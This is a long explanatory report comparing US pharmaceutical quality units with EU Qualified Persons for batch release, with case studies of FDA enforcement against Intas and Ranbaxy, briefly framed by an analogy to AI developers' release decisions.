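# US Pharmaceutical Quality Units and Executive Liability Compared with EU Personal Certification, and What Each Implies for AI Developers

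## How a batch of medicine is released in the United States and in the European Union

Pharmaceutical companies make medicines in batches. A batch is the quantity made in one production cycle, perhaps a few thousand vials or a few million tablets, and the company approves or rejects it as a whole. Release is the decision that a batch may go on sale. Each batch needs its own decision because a regulator approves a medicine's recipe, process and factory, which does not guarantee that every production run goes as it should. Patients cannot check for themselves, since a tablet with too little active ingredient looks like any other tablet.

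In both the United States and the European Union, the company itself decides whether to release a batch of medicine, although a government laboratory must also clear batches of some vaccines and blood products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each manufacturer to have a quality unit, a department with the power to approve or reject batches. EU law instead requires a named individual with prescribed qualifications, the Qualified Person (QP), to certify each batch before release. Quality staff and QPs both work for a company that earns nothing from a batch while it is in quarantine. They therefore face commercial pressure, which here means pressure from revenue, deadlines, competitors or contracts to release a product that should stay on hold under the rules. AI developers face a similar problem because they also largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for release.

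Both systems rest on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required standards for making, testing and documenting medicines. In the United States, a medicine made in breach of GMP is legally "adulterated" even if every tablet is chemically perfect, and a company that ships it across state lines commits an offence. Because GMP covers how a medicine is made as well as what it contains, much of what follows concerns records.

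### The quality unit in the United States

The FDA's manufacturing rules for finished medicines are in part 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 21 CFR 211. Four short paragraphs in *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* set out the powers of the quality unit, for which "quality control unit" is the older name. The section is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code.

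Paragraph (a), the most important, gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, closures such as caps and stoppers, half-finished material, packaging, labels and finished medicines. The unit can therefore act early, rejecting a drum of ingredient at the factory door or a powder blend before anyone presses it into tablets. The unit must have the authority as well as the responsibility, so a company that holds its quality staff responsible for bad batches but lets the plant manager decide what ships is in breach, even if every batch turns out fine.

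The same paragraph gives the unit authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. It also requires a company's own quality unit to approve or reject any medicine that another firm makes, packs or stores for the company.

Paragraph (b) requires that the quality unit have access to adequate laboratory facilities for testing, though the company need not own them. Without a laboratory, the unit would have to rely on the production department's account of what is in the tablets.

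Under paragraph (c), the unit approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects the identity, strength, quality or purity of the medicine. A specification is a list of tests with the limits that a batch must meet. A company with a batch just outside the limits would therefore need the unit's approval to loosen them.

Paragraph (d) requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and to follow them. Inspectors can then compare what people did with what the company wrote. For years, FDA inspectors have cited this paragraph more than almost any other clause.

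Before a company releases or distributes each batch, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires its quality unit to review and approve all production and control records for the batch, including those for packaging and labelling, and to determine whether staff followed every approved written procedure. For a batch of tablets, these records cover everything from the weighing of the ingredients to the count of printed labels.

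The section also requires the company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the expected range, and any failure of a batch or one of its components to meet a specification. A low yield, such as 930,000 tablets from ingredients for a million, means that material has gone missing, while a high yield may mean that something was added that did not belong there. The investigation must be thorough, even if the batch has already left the warehouse. It must cover other batches of the same medicine, and other medicines, that may share the fault, and the company must keep a written record of it with conclusions and follow-up.

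Together, the two sections give the quality unit strong formal authority, but they omit several things a newcomer might expect.

The firm does not have to name an individual to approve a batch. The FDA's definitions, in part 210 of the same title, let the firm designate any person or part of the organisation as its quality unit. Employees sign the batch record as staff, and the approval is the company's.

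No one needs a licence either. A neighbouring section requires employees to have the education, training and experience they need for their tasks, but the employer judges whether they do. There is no degree requirement or examination, and no register from which a regulator could strike someone.

Part 211 does not protect quality staff from dismissal. A chief executive who disagrees with the head of quality can replace that person the next day without notifying the FDA.

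The last gap is in reporting. Part 211 provides for reports to the company's own management, requiring procedures for telling the responsible officials in writing about any investigation in which they were not personally involved. A separate rule requires the holder of a medicine's approval to alert the FDA within three working days when a batch already on the market fails its specification. That rule does not cover a failing batch still in the warehouse or a dispute over whether to ship it. The agency learns of those through an inspection, a complaint or a whistleblower, often long afterwards.

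A department has some advantages over an individual. It can keep working when one person falls ill, it can hold more expertise than any one person has, and an executive who wants to improperly influence its decisions has to persuade more people. But its independence depends almost entirely on the company that staffs and pays it.

### The Qualified Person in the European Union

The QP's legal basis is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's general code on medicines for human use. Member states must write the directive's content into national law, so details vary from country to country. France, for example, gives the role to a "responsible pharmacist" who has broader responsibilities.

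A company needs a manufacturing authorisation to make or import medicines, and Article 41 requires it to have at least one QP to get that authorisation. Under Article 48, the company must then have a QP at its disposal "permanently and continuously", so if its only QP resigns, it cannot lawfully release anything until it has another. Article 48 also allows an authorisation holder with the right qualifications to act as their own QP, so the law does not require the QP to be separate from the owner.

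Under Article 49, a QP needs a university qualification after at least four years of study in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover a dozen basic subjects, from analytical chemistry to toxicology. A course of three and a half years is enough if it is followed by a year of practical training and a university-level examination. The candidate must also have spent at least two years with authorised manufacturers, working on the analysis and quality testing of medicines. This period is a year shorter after a five-year course and eighteen months shorter after a six-year one.

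Under Article 51, the QP for a medicine made in the EU is responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in compliance with national law and the marketing authorisation. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's approval of the medicine, and it specifies what the medicine must contain and how the company must make it. The QP must then certify each batch's compliance in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. The duty applies "without prejudice to his relationship with the holder of the manufacturing authorization", which means the QP has this legal duty in addition to the usual obligations of an employee or contractor to the company.

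Under Article 51, each batch imported from outside the EU must be tested again in a member state. This testing must include a full qualitative analysis (what is in it), a quantitative analysis of at least all the active substances (how much), and any other tests required by the marketing authorisation. The tests do not have to be repeated if the batch moves to another member state with control reports signed by the QP. The QP can skip the import tests only if the EU has an arrangement with the exporting country that ensures equivalent standards and testing there. Such an arrangement has covered most medicines from the United States since 2019. India and China, which supply a large share of the world's generic medicines and ingredients, have no such arrangement, so their finished products must be tested in the EU before sale.

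Retesting is a check on a distant factory, because the second laboratory has less reason to please the first. But the laboratory tests only a sample, and it finds only what the specification has a test for. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide that deals with batch release, allows importers to take samples at the foreign plant instead of from the delivered goods, if they show by audit and scientific study that those samples represent the batch after transport. The importer must then also test at random after arrival and notify the authority of any unexpected or confirmed failing result.

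Annex 16, which came into operation in April 2016, also explains how one person can vouch for a process that may span several sites and hundreds of steps. It divides release into three parts: staff check the manufacture and testing of the batch, a QP certifies it, and the company then moves it into saleable stock. Until the batch is certified, it must stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The safeguards that hold it may be physical, such as a locked area, or electronic, such as a computer system that blocks shipment.

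The QP may delegate much of the checking to trained staff or outside parties. The European Commission lists 21 points that the QP must ensure but need not check personally, including that the test results meet the specification in the marketing authorisation, that the records are complete, that the suppliers have been audited, and that any investigation into the batch has gone far enough "to support certification". The Commission accepts that the QP will have to rely on the company's quality system for this, and says the QP should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. When several sites share the work, each site in the EU needs its own QP, who at least confirms in writing that the steps done there met GMP. The certifying QP may rely on those confirmations under a written agreement.

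The Qualified Person (QP) has a much shorter list of personal duties. The QP must personally ensure that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that any extra duties under national law are met, and that the certification is recorded in the register. The annex's model certificate is written in the first person singular. The signatory certifies that all manufacturing stages were "carried out in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU", and adds their name, signature and the date.

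Only a QP may sign, and one stated purpose of the procedure is to make the QPs involved readily identifiable if a defect or a recall follows. The required degree and years of experience and the threat of suspension also apply to an individual, and they would be pointless if that person could delegate the signature to an assistant. Another QP may certify the batch instead, but then takes on the responsibility for it.

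The QP's certificate covers every stage, but it is based mostly on other people's records. If those records are false, even a conscientious QP may certify a bad batch. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the quality system behind the records.

That system is itself a legal requirement, and manufacturers in the EU have quality departments too. The EU's GMP guide requires a head of quality control who is independent of the head of production, and much of the list of 21 points describes the quality department's routine work. The QP is required in addition to this department. The company that holds the marketing authorisation, not the QP, keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine over its lifetime.

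Article 52 requires member states to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or through a professional code of conduct. Member states may also provide for a QP's temporary suspension, which can begin when the authority opens proceedings for failure in those duties, before anything has been proved. This is a serious threat to someone whose livelihood depends on the right to certify. However, member states don't have to provide for suspension, and the European Parliament and Council set no penalty of their own, so each country decides how strongly to enforce the rule.

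The Directive gives the Qualified Person (QP) limited protection against the employer. Article 46 requires the company to enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities, and to inform the authority immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. It does not prohibit the company from dismissing a QP who refuses to sign, or require it to give the authority a reason for the replacement. Still, the FDA gets no such notice, and a regulator that receives two in a year from the same factory has grounds to inspect it.

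### What the EU's reform changes

These article numbers will soon be out of date. The EU has been rewriting its medicines law since 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026) contains the final compromise text, dated 24 February 2026. The European Parliament gave the reform its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times's *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The new directive repeals Directive 2001/83/EC, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a notice from ECA, a European training organisation for GMP specialists.

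The old rules still apply for now. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the new directive enters into force twenty days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, and member states then have 24 months to put it into national law. Even if it had been published on the day of the Parliament's vote, the old Articles 48 to 52 would have governed batch release until mid-December 2028.

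The QP role survives in a June 2025 draft from the Council of the European Union. Articles 151 to 154 set out duties of certification and import testing that match the old ones almost word for word, though the published act may renumber the articles again. The draft adds that the QP must live and work in the Union and have experience that fits the type of product. A QP at a central factory also oversees "decentralised sites", small outposts that do some of the manufacturing or testing under the central factory's authorisation. The draft extends a suspension to every manufacturing authorisation concerned, so that a suspended QP could not carry on at a second company, but the final act may not have kept this provision. The entry conditions move to an annex and, according to ECA's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, "do not bring a real relief".

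None of this changes the balance between the QP and the employer. The reform had other aims, which Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) summarizes as preventing shortages, improving access to treatments and boosting innovation.

### One tablet batch in both systems

Suppose a factory makes a million tablets that should each contain 500 mg of active ingredient. The specification allows between 95 and 105 percent of that amount. The laboratory tests a sample and gets 93.8 percent, or 469 mg, which is an out-of-specification result. The batch passes every other test. A wholesaler is waiting for it, and the contract has a penalty for late delivery.

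In the United States the investigation under section 211.192 starts at once, normally in the laboratory. Investigators check whether the analyst weighed and diluted the sample correctly and whether the instrument was working properly. If the notebook shows a wrong dilution, the laboratory can discard the result, explain why in writing and test again. The quality unit reviews the file with the rest of the batch record and, if everything is in order, approves the batch, and the tablets reach the wholesaler a few days late.

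If the investigation instead confirms the low result, the quality unit must reject the batch under another section of part 211, which covers medicines that fail their specification. The company may be able to reprocess the material, but it cannot ship the tablets as they are.

The hard case lies between these two. The laboratory finds no error, the production records look normal, and the repeat tests come out at 98 or 99 percent. These good results don't settle whether to release the batch, because repetition alone can produce them. If each test of a poor batch has only a 30 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A laboratory that keeps testing until it gets a pass will nearly always get one. In its guidance on such results, the FDA therefore expects companies to fix the number of retests in advance and keep every result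 in the record, including the first. After a full investigation, the quality unit may still release the batch if it can justify the view that 93.8 percent does not reflect the batch as a whole.

That is a judgement, and pressure to supply the waiting customer can affect it. The sales director can apply that pressure without asking anyone to lie, simply by asking whether the investigation really has to extend to the previous four batches, or whether it could close by Thursday. The rules entitle the head of quality to refuse. But if management replaces her and her successor signs, no form goes to the FDA, and the evidence stays in a file that an inspector may or may not open two years later.

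In the EU, the quality department investigates in the same way as in the US, then sends the file to the QP. If the investigation confirms a failure, such as too little active ingredient in a tablet, the QP cannot certify the batch, just as it could not be released in the US. The European Commission lets a QP certify a batch after an unexpected deviation from the approved process or test method, such as a mixer running ten minutes too long, but only if the batch meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

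In the hard case, the QP has to decide whether the investigation has gone far enough to support certification. Her American counterpart faces much the same question, but the QP must sign the decision in her own name. If she refuses, the tablets stay in quarantine. The Directive does not forbid management from asking a second QP to review the file, but that person would have to risk their own qualification to certify a batch that a colleague has refused. If management removes the first QP without warning, it must inform the authority immediately.

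If the tablets had come from India, a European laboratory would also have retested them. A result of 99 percent there would be reassuring, but the QP would still have to be satisfied with the investigation into the factory's own low result.

Judging by the rules alone, the EU system's advantage is smaller than the contrast between a department and a named person suggests. The QP sees the same evidence as a quality unit would and depends on the same employer. The EU adds a second decision, made by someone who could lose their licence, and a small chance that the regulator hears of trouble early.

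### The FDA's enforcement steps

The FDA plays no part in the tablet example until someone finds the file, but it can then take considerable action. The steps below run roughly from mild to severe. The agency can skip some of them, and it needs the Department of Justice for anything that goes to court.

1. Inspectors list their findings on a Form 483 and hand it to the company's management at the end of the visit.
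2. The FDA grades the inspection, at worst as "official action indicated".
3. It sends a warning letter, a published letter that lists serious violations and demands correction, and whose force in practice depends partly on how badly patients need the medicine.
4. It can withhold approval of new medicines that the company plans to make at the same factory.
5. It can place a foreign factory on import alert, so that border officials may detain its products without testing them.
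6. It can press the company to recall batches, which most companies then do voluntarily.
7. With a court's permission, US marshals can seize the goods.
8. A court can order the company to stop or reform, often through a consent decree, an order on agreed terms whose breach is contempt of court.
9. Prosecutors can charge the company or its executives, and under the Park doctrine they can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent the violation without proving intent.

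## Intas Pharmaceuticals: warning letters when the drug is in short supply

Intas Pharmaceuticals is an Indian maker of generic medicines. In 2022 its factory at Pharmez, a special economic zone near Ahmedabad, supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Cisplatin is an old chemotherapy drug given by infusion to treat testicular, bladder, lung and several other cancers. FDA inspectors visited the factory between 22 November and 2 December 2022, and their findings led to an import alert and a warning letter. But a national shortage of cisplatin began before the FDA issued either one, and it limited what the agency was willing to do.

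### Torn records in the laboratory

FDA (2022) recorded the findings in a 36-page Form 483. On the first day, the inspectors found bags of torn-up GMP documents in the factory's scrap areas. They found more bags about 150 metres away, on a truck that was waiting for clearance to leave the zone. Employees helped the inspectors piece together some of the scraps, which included weighing slips and test printouts, some of them for tablets on sale in the United States.

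One quality control officer later said that when he heard inspectors were heading for the room with the laboratory balances, he tore up the printouts of a test that had gone badly, threw them in a bin and poured acid over them. An inspector found the bag under a staircase, wet and smelling strongly of chemicals. The laboratory's general manager said an employee had spilled acid on the floor and wiped it up with tissues, an explanation the inspectors called misleading.

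An assistant manager in the quality unit had noticed the destruction and reported it to a senior manager at about two o'clock that afternoon. Six days later, with inspectors still on site, the senior manager had not opened an investigation, and the report had gone no higher.

Other findings bear more directly on whether batches were fit for release. Laboratory staff recorded no microbes on a swab from the vial-filling area, but inspectors saw colonies growing on the plate. Analysts also adjusted chromatography results by hand. Chromatography produces a curve in which the area under each peak shows how much of a substance the sample contains, so moving the baseline changes the result. In one case this lowered an impurity reading that should have triggered an investigation, and Intas used the lower figure to support a longer shelf life. In another, a passing result became a failing one when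 staff reprocessed the data consistently in front of the inspectors.

The inspectors described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight of documents. Since August 2020 the company had logged five cases of missing records, which it blamed mainly on staff error. It took no corrective action in four of them.

Production and engineering staff also destroyed records, but much of the misconduct happened in the quality control laboratory, which is part of the quality unit. The unit's legal power to reject a batch was of little use when its own staff hid results that might have justified a rejection. The inspectors did not establish whether pressure to ship led to the misconduct. The officer with the acid described a panic about the inspection, and sales targets may or may not have contributed to it.

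### The shortage and the exempted drugs

Intas chose to suspend production to deal with the findings, although a Form 483 does not order a factory to stop. In February 2023 the FDA declared a shortage of cisplatin. Other manufacturers could not quickly replace half of the national supply, and hospitals rationed what they had. By spring, carboplatin, the usual substitute, which Intas also made, was running short as well.

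The FDA therefore chose its penalties when the drug was already scarce. It placed the factory on import alert on 1 June 2023. In a letter to the company the next day, FDA (2023) listed 25 "medically necessary" drugs it had exempted from the alert because of the risk of shortages. The list included 16 injectables, among them cisplatin and carboplatin, and nine oral medicines. ICRA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), a note from an Indian credit rating agency, reports management's count of 26 exempt products out of about 45 made at the plant. By either count, more than half the range could still enter the United States.

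The FDA warning letter that followed in July, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), gives examples of misconduct involving two of the exempted drugs. It describes an analyst who weighed the same samples of amitriptyline, an antidepressant, several times and admitted that he had not reported every result. It also describes an undercount of microbes in samples taken for a carboplatin batch.

The FDA attached conditions. An independent third party had to review each batch's full manufacturing and test records and certify that the batch met its quality requirements and had no link to the data problems. An outside laboratory had to run every test three times on batches already made and waiting for distribution. Intas also had to tell the FDA before releasing any batch that had produced an out-of-specification result.

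This third-party review resembles the work of a QP, except that the FDA allowed the reviewer to certify a batch up to 45 days after its release. If the reviewer had serious concerns about a batch, the FDA was to be notified within three working days, but a hospital might have used the vials by then. The reviewers were consultants hired by Intas.

The FDA also allowed temporary imports of cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer whose version it had not approved. The shortage lasted until June 2024.

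### How the warning letter works

FDA dated the warning letter 28 July 2023, almost eight months after the inspection ended. Intas had replied to the Form 483 in December 2022, and the agency called that reply inadequate on four of the five violations. For example, Intas had promised new procedures and a consultant but had not explained why its managers had failed to supervise the laboratory.

The warning letter went to Nimish Chudgar, the chief executive and managing director, whose family owns about 84 percent of the company, according to ICRA. Sending it to him matters because a quality department cannot increase its own budget or overrule the people who appoint its head. Publishing the letter adds some pressure because customers and lenders can read it too.

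The first of the five violations is a breach of section 211.22. The FDA wrote that the quality unit at Intas was "not enabled to exercise proper authority and/or has insufficiently implemented its responsibilities", which leaves open whether the unit had too little power or failed to use the power it had. Executives would have to correct a lack of power, while a failure to use it may require replacing people in the laboratory.

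The agency's demands covered both. It asked for a plan to give the quality department "the authority and resources to effectively function", including:

- a complete review of each batch before the department decides whether to release it;
- the department's oversight and approval of investigations;
- an account of how top management supports quality, including whether it provides resources in time to deal with new problems.

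Intas also had to commission an independent review of every out-of-specification result that it had dismissed in the previous three years. The FDA wanted current and former employees interviewed, preferably by outsiders, and asked Intas to state whether the people responsible for the lapses could still influence its data. It also asked the company to commit to annual audits by a consultant for at least two years.

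The company had 15 working days to respond in writing. A company that cannot finish its corrections in that time explains why and gives a schedule for completing them. The letter imposes no fine.

If a company does nothing about a warning letter, the FDA may refuse to approve new medicines that list the factory as their manufacturer, and it may keep turning away the factory's goods at the border. Blocking imports is the main threat to a plant in India, because seizures and court orders are much harder to use there. The FDA had already blocked this factory's imports eight weeks before the letter, with the 25 exceptions.

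In the letter, the FDA also asked Intas to contact the agency's Drug Shortages Staff immediately if the company was considering any step likely to disrupt supply. The wording is standard and the precaution is sensible, but the request is in tension with the letter's threats because a manufacturer with few competitors can tell from it how much the agency fears losing its products.

The FDA had already made similar observations at the plant in May 2019, and Intas had responded by proposing specific remedies. In 2023, the agency concluded that executive oversight was inadequate.

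### Two more factories

The FDA inspected a second Intas plant near Ahmedabad, at Matoda, in May 2023 and issued another warning letter, also titled *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), on 21 November. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, visual inspectors at the plant had been manipulating counts of particles and other defects since 2021 to keep products within the rejection limits. This is closer to a release decision under commercial pressure than the torn printouts are, because a false count could let the company sell a batch that should have failed.

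On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent Intas a warning letter about a third plant, at Dehradun in northern India, again citing section 211.22 (*Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, 2026). A quality assurance employee had told a software supplier to change electronic batch records after the fact. One change replaced the identification number of the employee who had dispensed material for a batch of tablets. The system's audit trail, which automatically logs who altered what, did not show this change. Intas replied that the changes only corrected inaccuracies and that it had stopped making such requests. The FDA wanted to know why Intas had not opened an investigation when the errors were noticed.

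The Dehradun laboratory had also dismissed a low result as a "solution preparation error", although its first check had found the preparation satisfactory. This was the same kind of hard case as the 500 mg tablets, and the laboratory resolved it in the company's favour without conclusive evidence.

At Dehradun, the quality staff themselves breached section 211.22 by having the records changed, rather than being overruled by a production manager. Stronger protection from the production department would have made no difference, but the risk of losing a personal licence might have. The FDA demanded a plan to give the quality unit authority and resources, in almost the same words it had used about Pharmez in 2023.

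### Exemptions from import bans

The exceptions for Intas were part of a long-standing practice little known outside the FDA. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that since 2013 the agency had exempted drugs made at more than 20 foreign factories, nearly all in India, from import alerts, which ProPublica calls import bans. At least 150 drugs or their ingredients had entered the United States this way. The two banned Intas plants together received more than 50 exemptions, the most in the analysis, and 24 of their drugs were still exempt in mid-2025.

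The FDA granted the exemptions because of the risk of shortages. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre for most of the period, defended them to ProPublica as "a practical approach" and said the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer. A former official involved in the decisions argued that the extra tests and independent reviewers made the chance of an unsafe drug tiny. Current and former inspectors replied that these safeguards still relied on companies the FDA had banned partly because their test results were unreliable.

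The case for an exemption is strong for a drug like cisplatin. Treatment that includes it can cure most men with testicular cancer, and the harm from going without it is far more certain than the harm from a vial with doubtful records. But the need for supply does not explain two other features of the policy.

First, the FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs. Woodcock told ProPublica that testing was expensive and budgets were tight, but accepted that regular checks would have increased confidence. The agency also did not look for patterns of harm from these drugs in its complaints database. The reporters found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, two of them Intas plants. The complaints mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. These figures do not show that the drugs caused the harm, because patients who take cancer or epilepsy medicines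 are often already ill, and the FDA also received complaints about some of the same drugs from other manufacturers. The agency did not compare the two groups of complaints, though doing so might have settled the question.

The FDA also kept the exemptions quiet. Since 2012, Congress has required the agency to report each year on how it relaxes its rules to prevent shortages. According to ProPublica, the agency first mentioned these exemptions in 2024, in a single footnote. Woodcock said the FDA believed the drugs were safe and saw no need to make the matter public. Without this information, doctors and hospitals had little chance to choose another supplier where one existed.

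Commercial pressure on manufacturers can make a regulator worry about supply. Low prices had driven many competitors out of the market, which made the remaining factories harder to punish. Former officials told ProPublica that from about 2010 the FDA's shortage staff joined the discussion whenever its compliance team wanted to penalise a manufacturer after a bad inspection. One former compliance employee had argued repeatedly, without success, for a total ban on a factory.

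Exemptions could also stay in place after a factory failed a second inspection. Inspectors returned in June 2025 to the banned Halol factory of Sun Pharma, another large Indian manufacturer. They found problems much like the earlier ones, and the FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions, ProPublica reported.

In November 2026, the FDA announced plans to buy more medicines from pharmacies and wholesalers and test them, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026). The agency did not say how many drugs it would test, or what would happen to the maker of a drug that failed beyond publication of the results.

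### The cost to Intas, and its sales in Europe

The import alerts hurt Intas financially despite the exemptions. ICRA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2025) put US sales at about 5 percent of revenue in the year to March 2025, down from about 16 percent three years earlier, a fall of roughly two-thirds in rupees. The operating margin dropped from 21.7 to 12.2 percent over the same period, and ICRA names the cost of repairs and penalties for failing to supply customers among the causes. A company that holds medicines back can therefore also face penalties under its contracts. Both alerts were still in force in November 2025.

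Europe remained a large market for Intas, providing 39 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2022 and 40 percent in the year to March 2025. ICRA describes Intas as one of the largest suppliers of injected cancer medicines in the EU by volume. Neither fact shows that medicines from Pharmez kept reaching European patients, since Intas has 17 factories, including some in Europe. The QPs' registers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a QP kept certifying batches from Pharmez, or on what grounds.

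Any batch sent to the EU would have needed the import retest, which is more than the FDA required for most exempted batches before release. The retest could have caught a weak tablet but could not have restored the torn printouts.

No US penalty against an individual at Intas has become public. In its letters, the FDA asked whether the people responsible could still influence the data, but did not require their dismissal. The chief operating officer who received the Form 483 in December 2022 still held that post when he received the Dehradun letter in March 2026. The FDA did not accuse him of personal wrongdoing in either document, and under the rules the violations in both are the company's.

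## Ranbaxy: a consent decree that put named people in charge of quality

The FDA asked Intas to give its quality staff more authority, but it obtained a court order against Ranbaxy Laboratories, once India's largest drugmaker. The order created specific posts with specific powers and named three executives as defendants. It came in January 2012, more than seven years after some of the company's directors heard that much of its data was false.

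### What the directors heard in 2004

In August 2004, Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, received a report from the World Health Organization. Its inspectors had found that a contractor's test results for the company's AIDS drugs looked fabricated. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) used more than 1,000 confidential company documents to reconstruct what followed. Kumar asked a subordinate, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators, market by market.

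Thakur's team had enough for a first report after ten days. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of its 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Late that year Kumar showed 24 slides to a board committee that included the chief executive and the chairman. According to the slides, more than 200 products in over 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". He proposed to withdraw the compromised drugs, repeat the suspect tests and tell the regulators, and said he would resign unless he got full authority to do it. He resigned within two days. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, the annual report attributed his departure to "unforeseen personal problems".

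The commercial pressure came largely from a US law that gives the first company to challenge a brand's patent successfully 180 days of exclusive generic sales. During that time, the company can charge up to 80 percent of the brand's price, compared with about 5 percent once other generic makers enter the market. Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy sped up its applications by testing small development batches and telling the FDA they were the much larger batches the rules required. This fraud happened before the FDA approved the drug, so a quality unit that later checked commercial batches against the approved file would have been comparing them with false data.

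Some employees objected. One scientist refused to send data for an application in Spain because the data in the archive differed entirely from what the company had filed. An executive responsible for Europe wrote to colleagues that he did not intend "spending a stint in a European prison". Fear of personal punishment evidently affected at least one manager, but the company went on to make false statements to the FDA in 2006 and 2007, as it later admitted.

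Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. He denied it and said the IT department had planted the evidence. That August he began writing to regulators.

### From the import ban to the guilty plea

Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, passed an FDA inspection in December 2004. When inspectors returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information, they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written procedure allowed it. The agency had announced the visit almost three months ahead. It sent a warning letter in June and stopped considering new applications from the site, but drugs already on the market stayed on sale.

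In 2008 inspectors found that supervisors at a unit of Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant had signed for critical manufacturing steps on days when they were not there. A personal signature provides assurance only if the signer was in a position to know what happened.

That September the FDA placed Paonta Sahib and a second factory, Dewas, on import alert, which covered more than 30 drugs. It exempted only capsules of the antiviral ganciclovir, because Ranbaxy was the sole US supplier, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib*. In February 2009 the agency applied its Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib, under which it stopped reviewing any application with data from the site until the company showed the data were reliable.

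The consent decree followed in January 2012 and the criminal case ended on 13 May 2013. A subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies: one count of selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, two of failing to file required reports, and four of making false statements to the FDA. The group paid $500 million, which Florence, Luce and colleagues break down in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*: a $130 million criminal fine, $20 million in forfeiture, and $350 million to settle civil claims that the company had caused government health programmes to pay for substandard drugs. Thakur, the whistleblower, received about $48.6 million of this.

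Much of the admitted conduct concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength. Ranbaxy ran tests due at three, six and nine months all on the same day, and kept samples in a refrigerator at four degrees instead of a chamber at the proper temperature. Outside consultants, who reported to the company, pointed out the problems in 2003 and again in 2005. The company did not have to pass their findings on.

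Eban reported that no current or former Ranbaxy executive had been charged with a crime by the time the subsidiary pleaded guilty. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, which runs to 2023, lists two Justice Department actions (the decree and the plea) and no prosecution of an individual.

### How a consent decree works

A consent decree begins as a lawsuit. At the FDA's request, the Justice Department filed a complaint against Ranbaxy together with terms the two sides had already negotiated. A federal judge in Maryland then made those terms a court order. Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The government avoided a trial and got more detailed remedies than a judge would probably have written alone.

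The FDA also had to negotiate the decree with Ranbaxy, and sent the company a first draft in August 2010, about 17 months before the filing. In the meantime, the agency approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which brought in $600 million in six months. The factory that made it was not under suspicion, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) expressly excludes that application from the list of those needing an audit.

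Once a judge has signed the decree, the FDA no longer needs to win a new case each time it wants the company to act. Under paragraph XXVIII, the FDA can order Ranbaxy to stop making drugs for the US market, recall them, or take any other corrective action the agency considers necessary. Ranbaxy can object, but if the FDA stands by its order, the company must obey while the court reviews it. The judge looks only at the written record the FDA had before it, and may overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that favours the agency. Paragraph XXIX lets the FDA bring other Ranbaxy factories under the decree if it finds violations there.

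The company may ask the court to release it from the decree once it has met its main obligations and then stayed in continuous compliance for at least 60 months. The government has agreed not to oppose the request.

### The head of quality and the Chief Data Reliability Officer

Paragraph VIII requires the company to put one individual in charge of all quality assurance and quality control at the covered factories, which at first meant Paonta Sahib and Dewas. Section 211.22 would let a company spread that responsibility across a department. But Paragraph VIII sets no qualifications for the individual, who does not have to sign for each batch.

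Paragraph IX is far more detailed. Ranbaxy had 120 days to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States, headed by a Chief Data Reliability Officer. The office audits every application before it goes to the FDA, whichever of the group's factories the data came from. The officer then has several powers and duties:

- The officer can approve an application or prohibit the company from submitting it.
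- Each application must carry the officer's certification that, after diligent investigation and to the best of the officer's knowledge, the data are accurate and complete in all material respects.
- The officer reports directly to the managing director, and to the board in person and in writing at least once a year. A false statement must go before the next board meeting.
- The officer can recommend that the managing director discipline or dismiss an employee or withdraw an application, and must tell the FDA of any such recommendation within five days.

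The last of these addresses what happened to Kumar. He took his recommendations to the board, the board did nothing, and no regulator knew. The managing director can still reject the officer's recommendation, but the FDA will have a copy and can ask why.

Paragraph X adds a telephone line and a written channel through which employees can report suspected violations to the officer, anonymously if they wish. The officer must look into every report and keep a log, which the FDA can demand to see.

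The officer is still an employee, and the decree does not protect them from dismissal. The company does not have to explain a replacement to the FDA, which would see the new name in a quarterly list of people who had received copies of the decree.

### Outside experts

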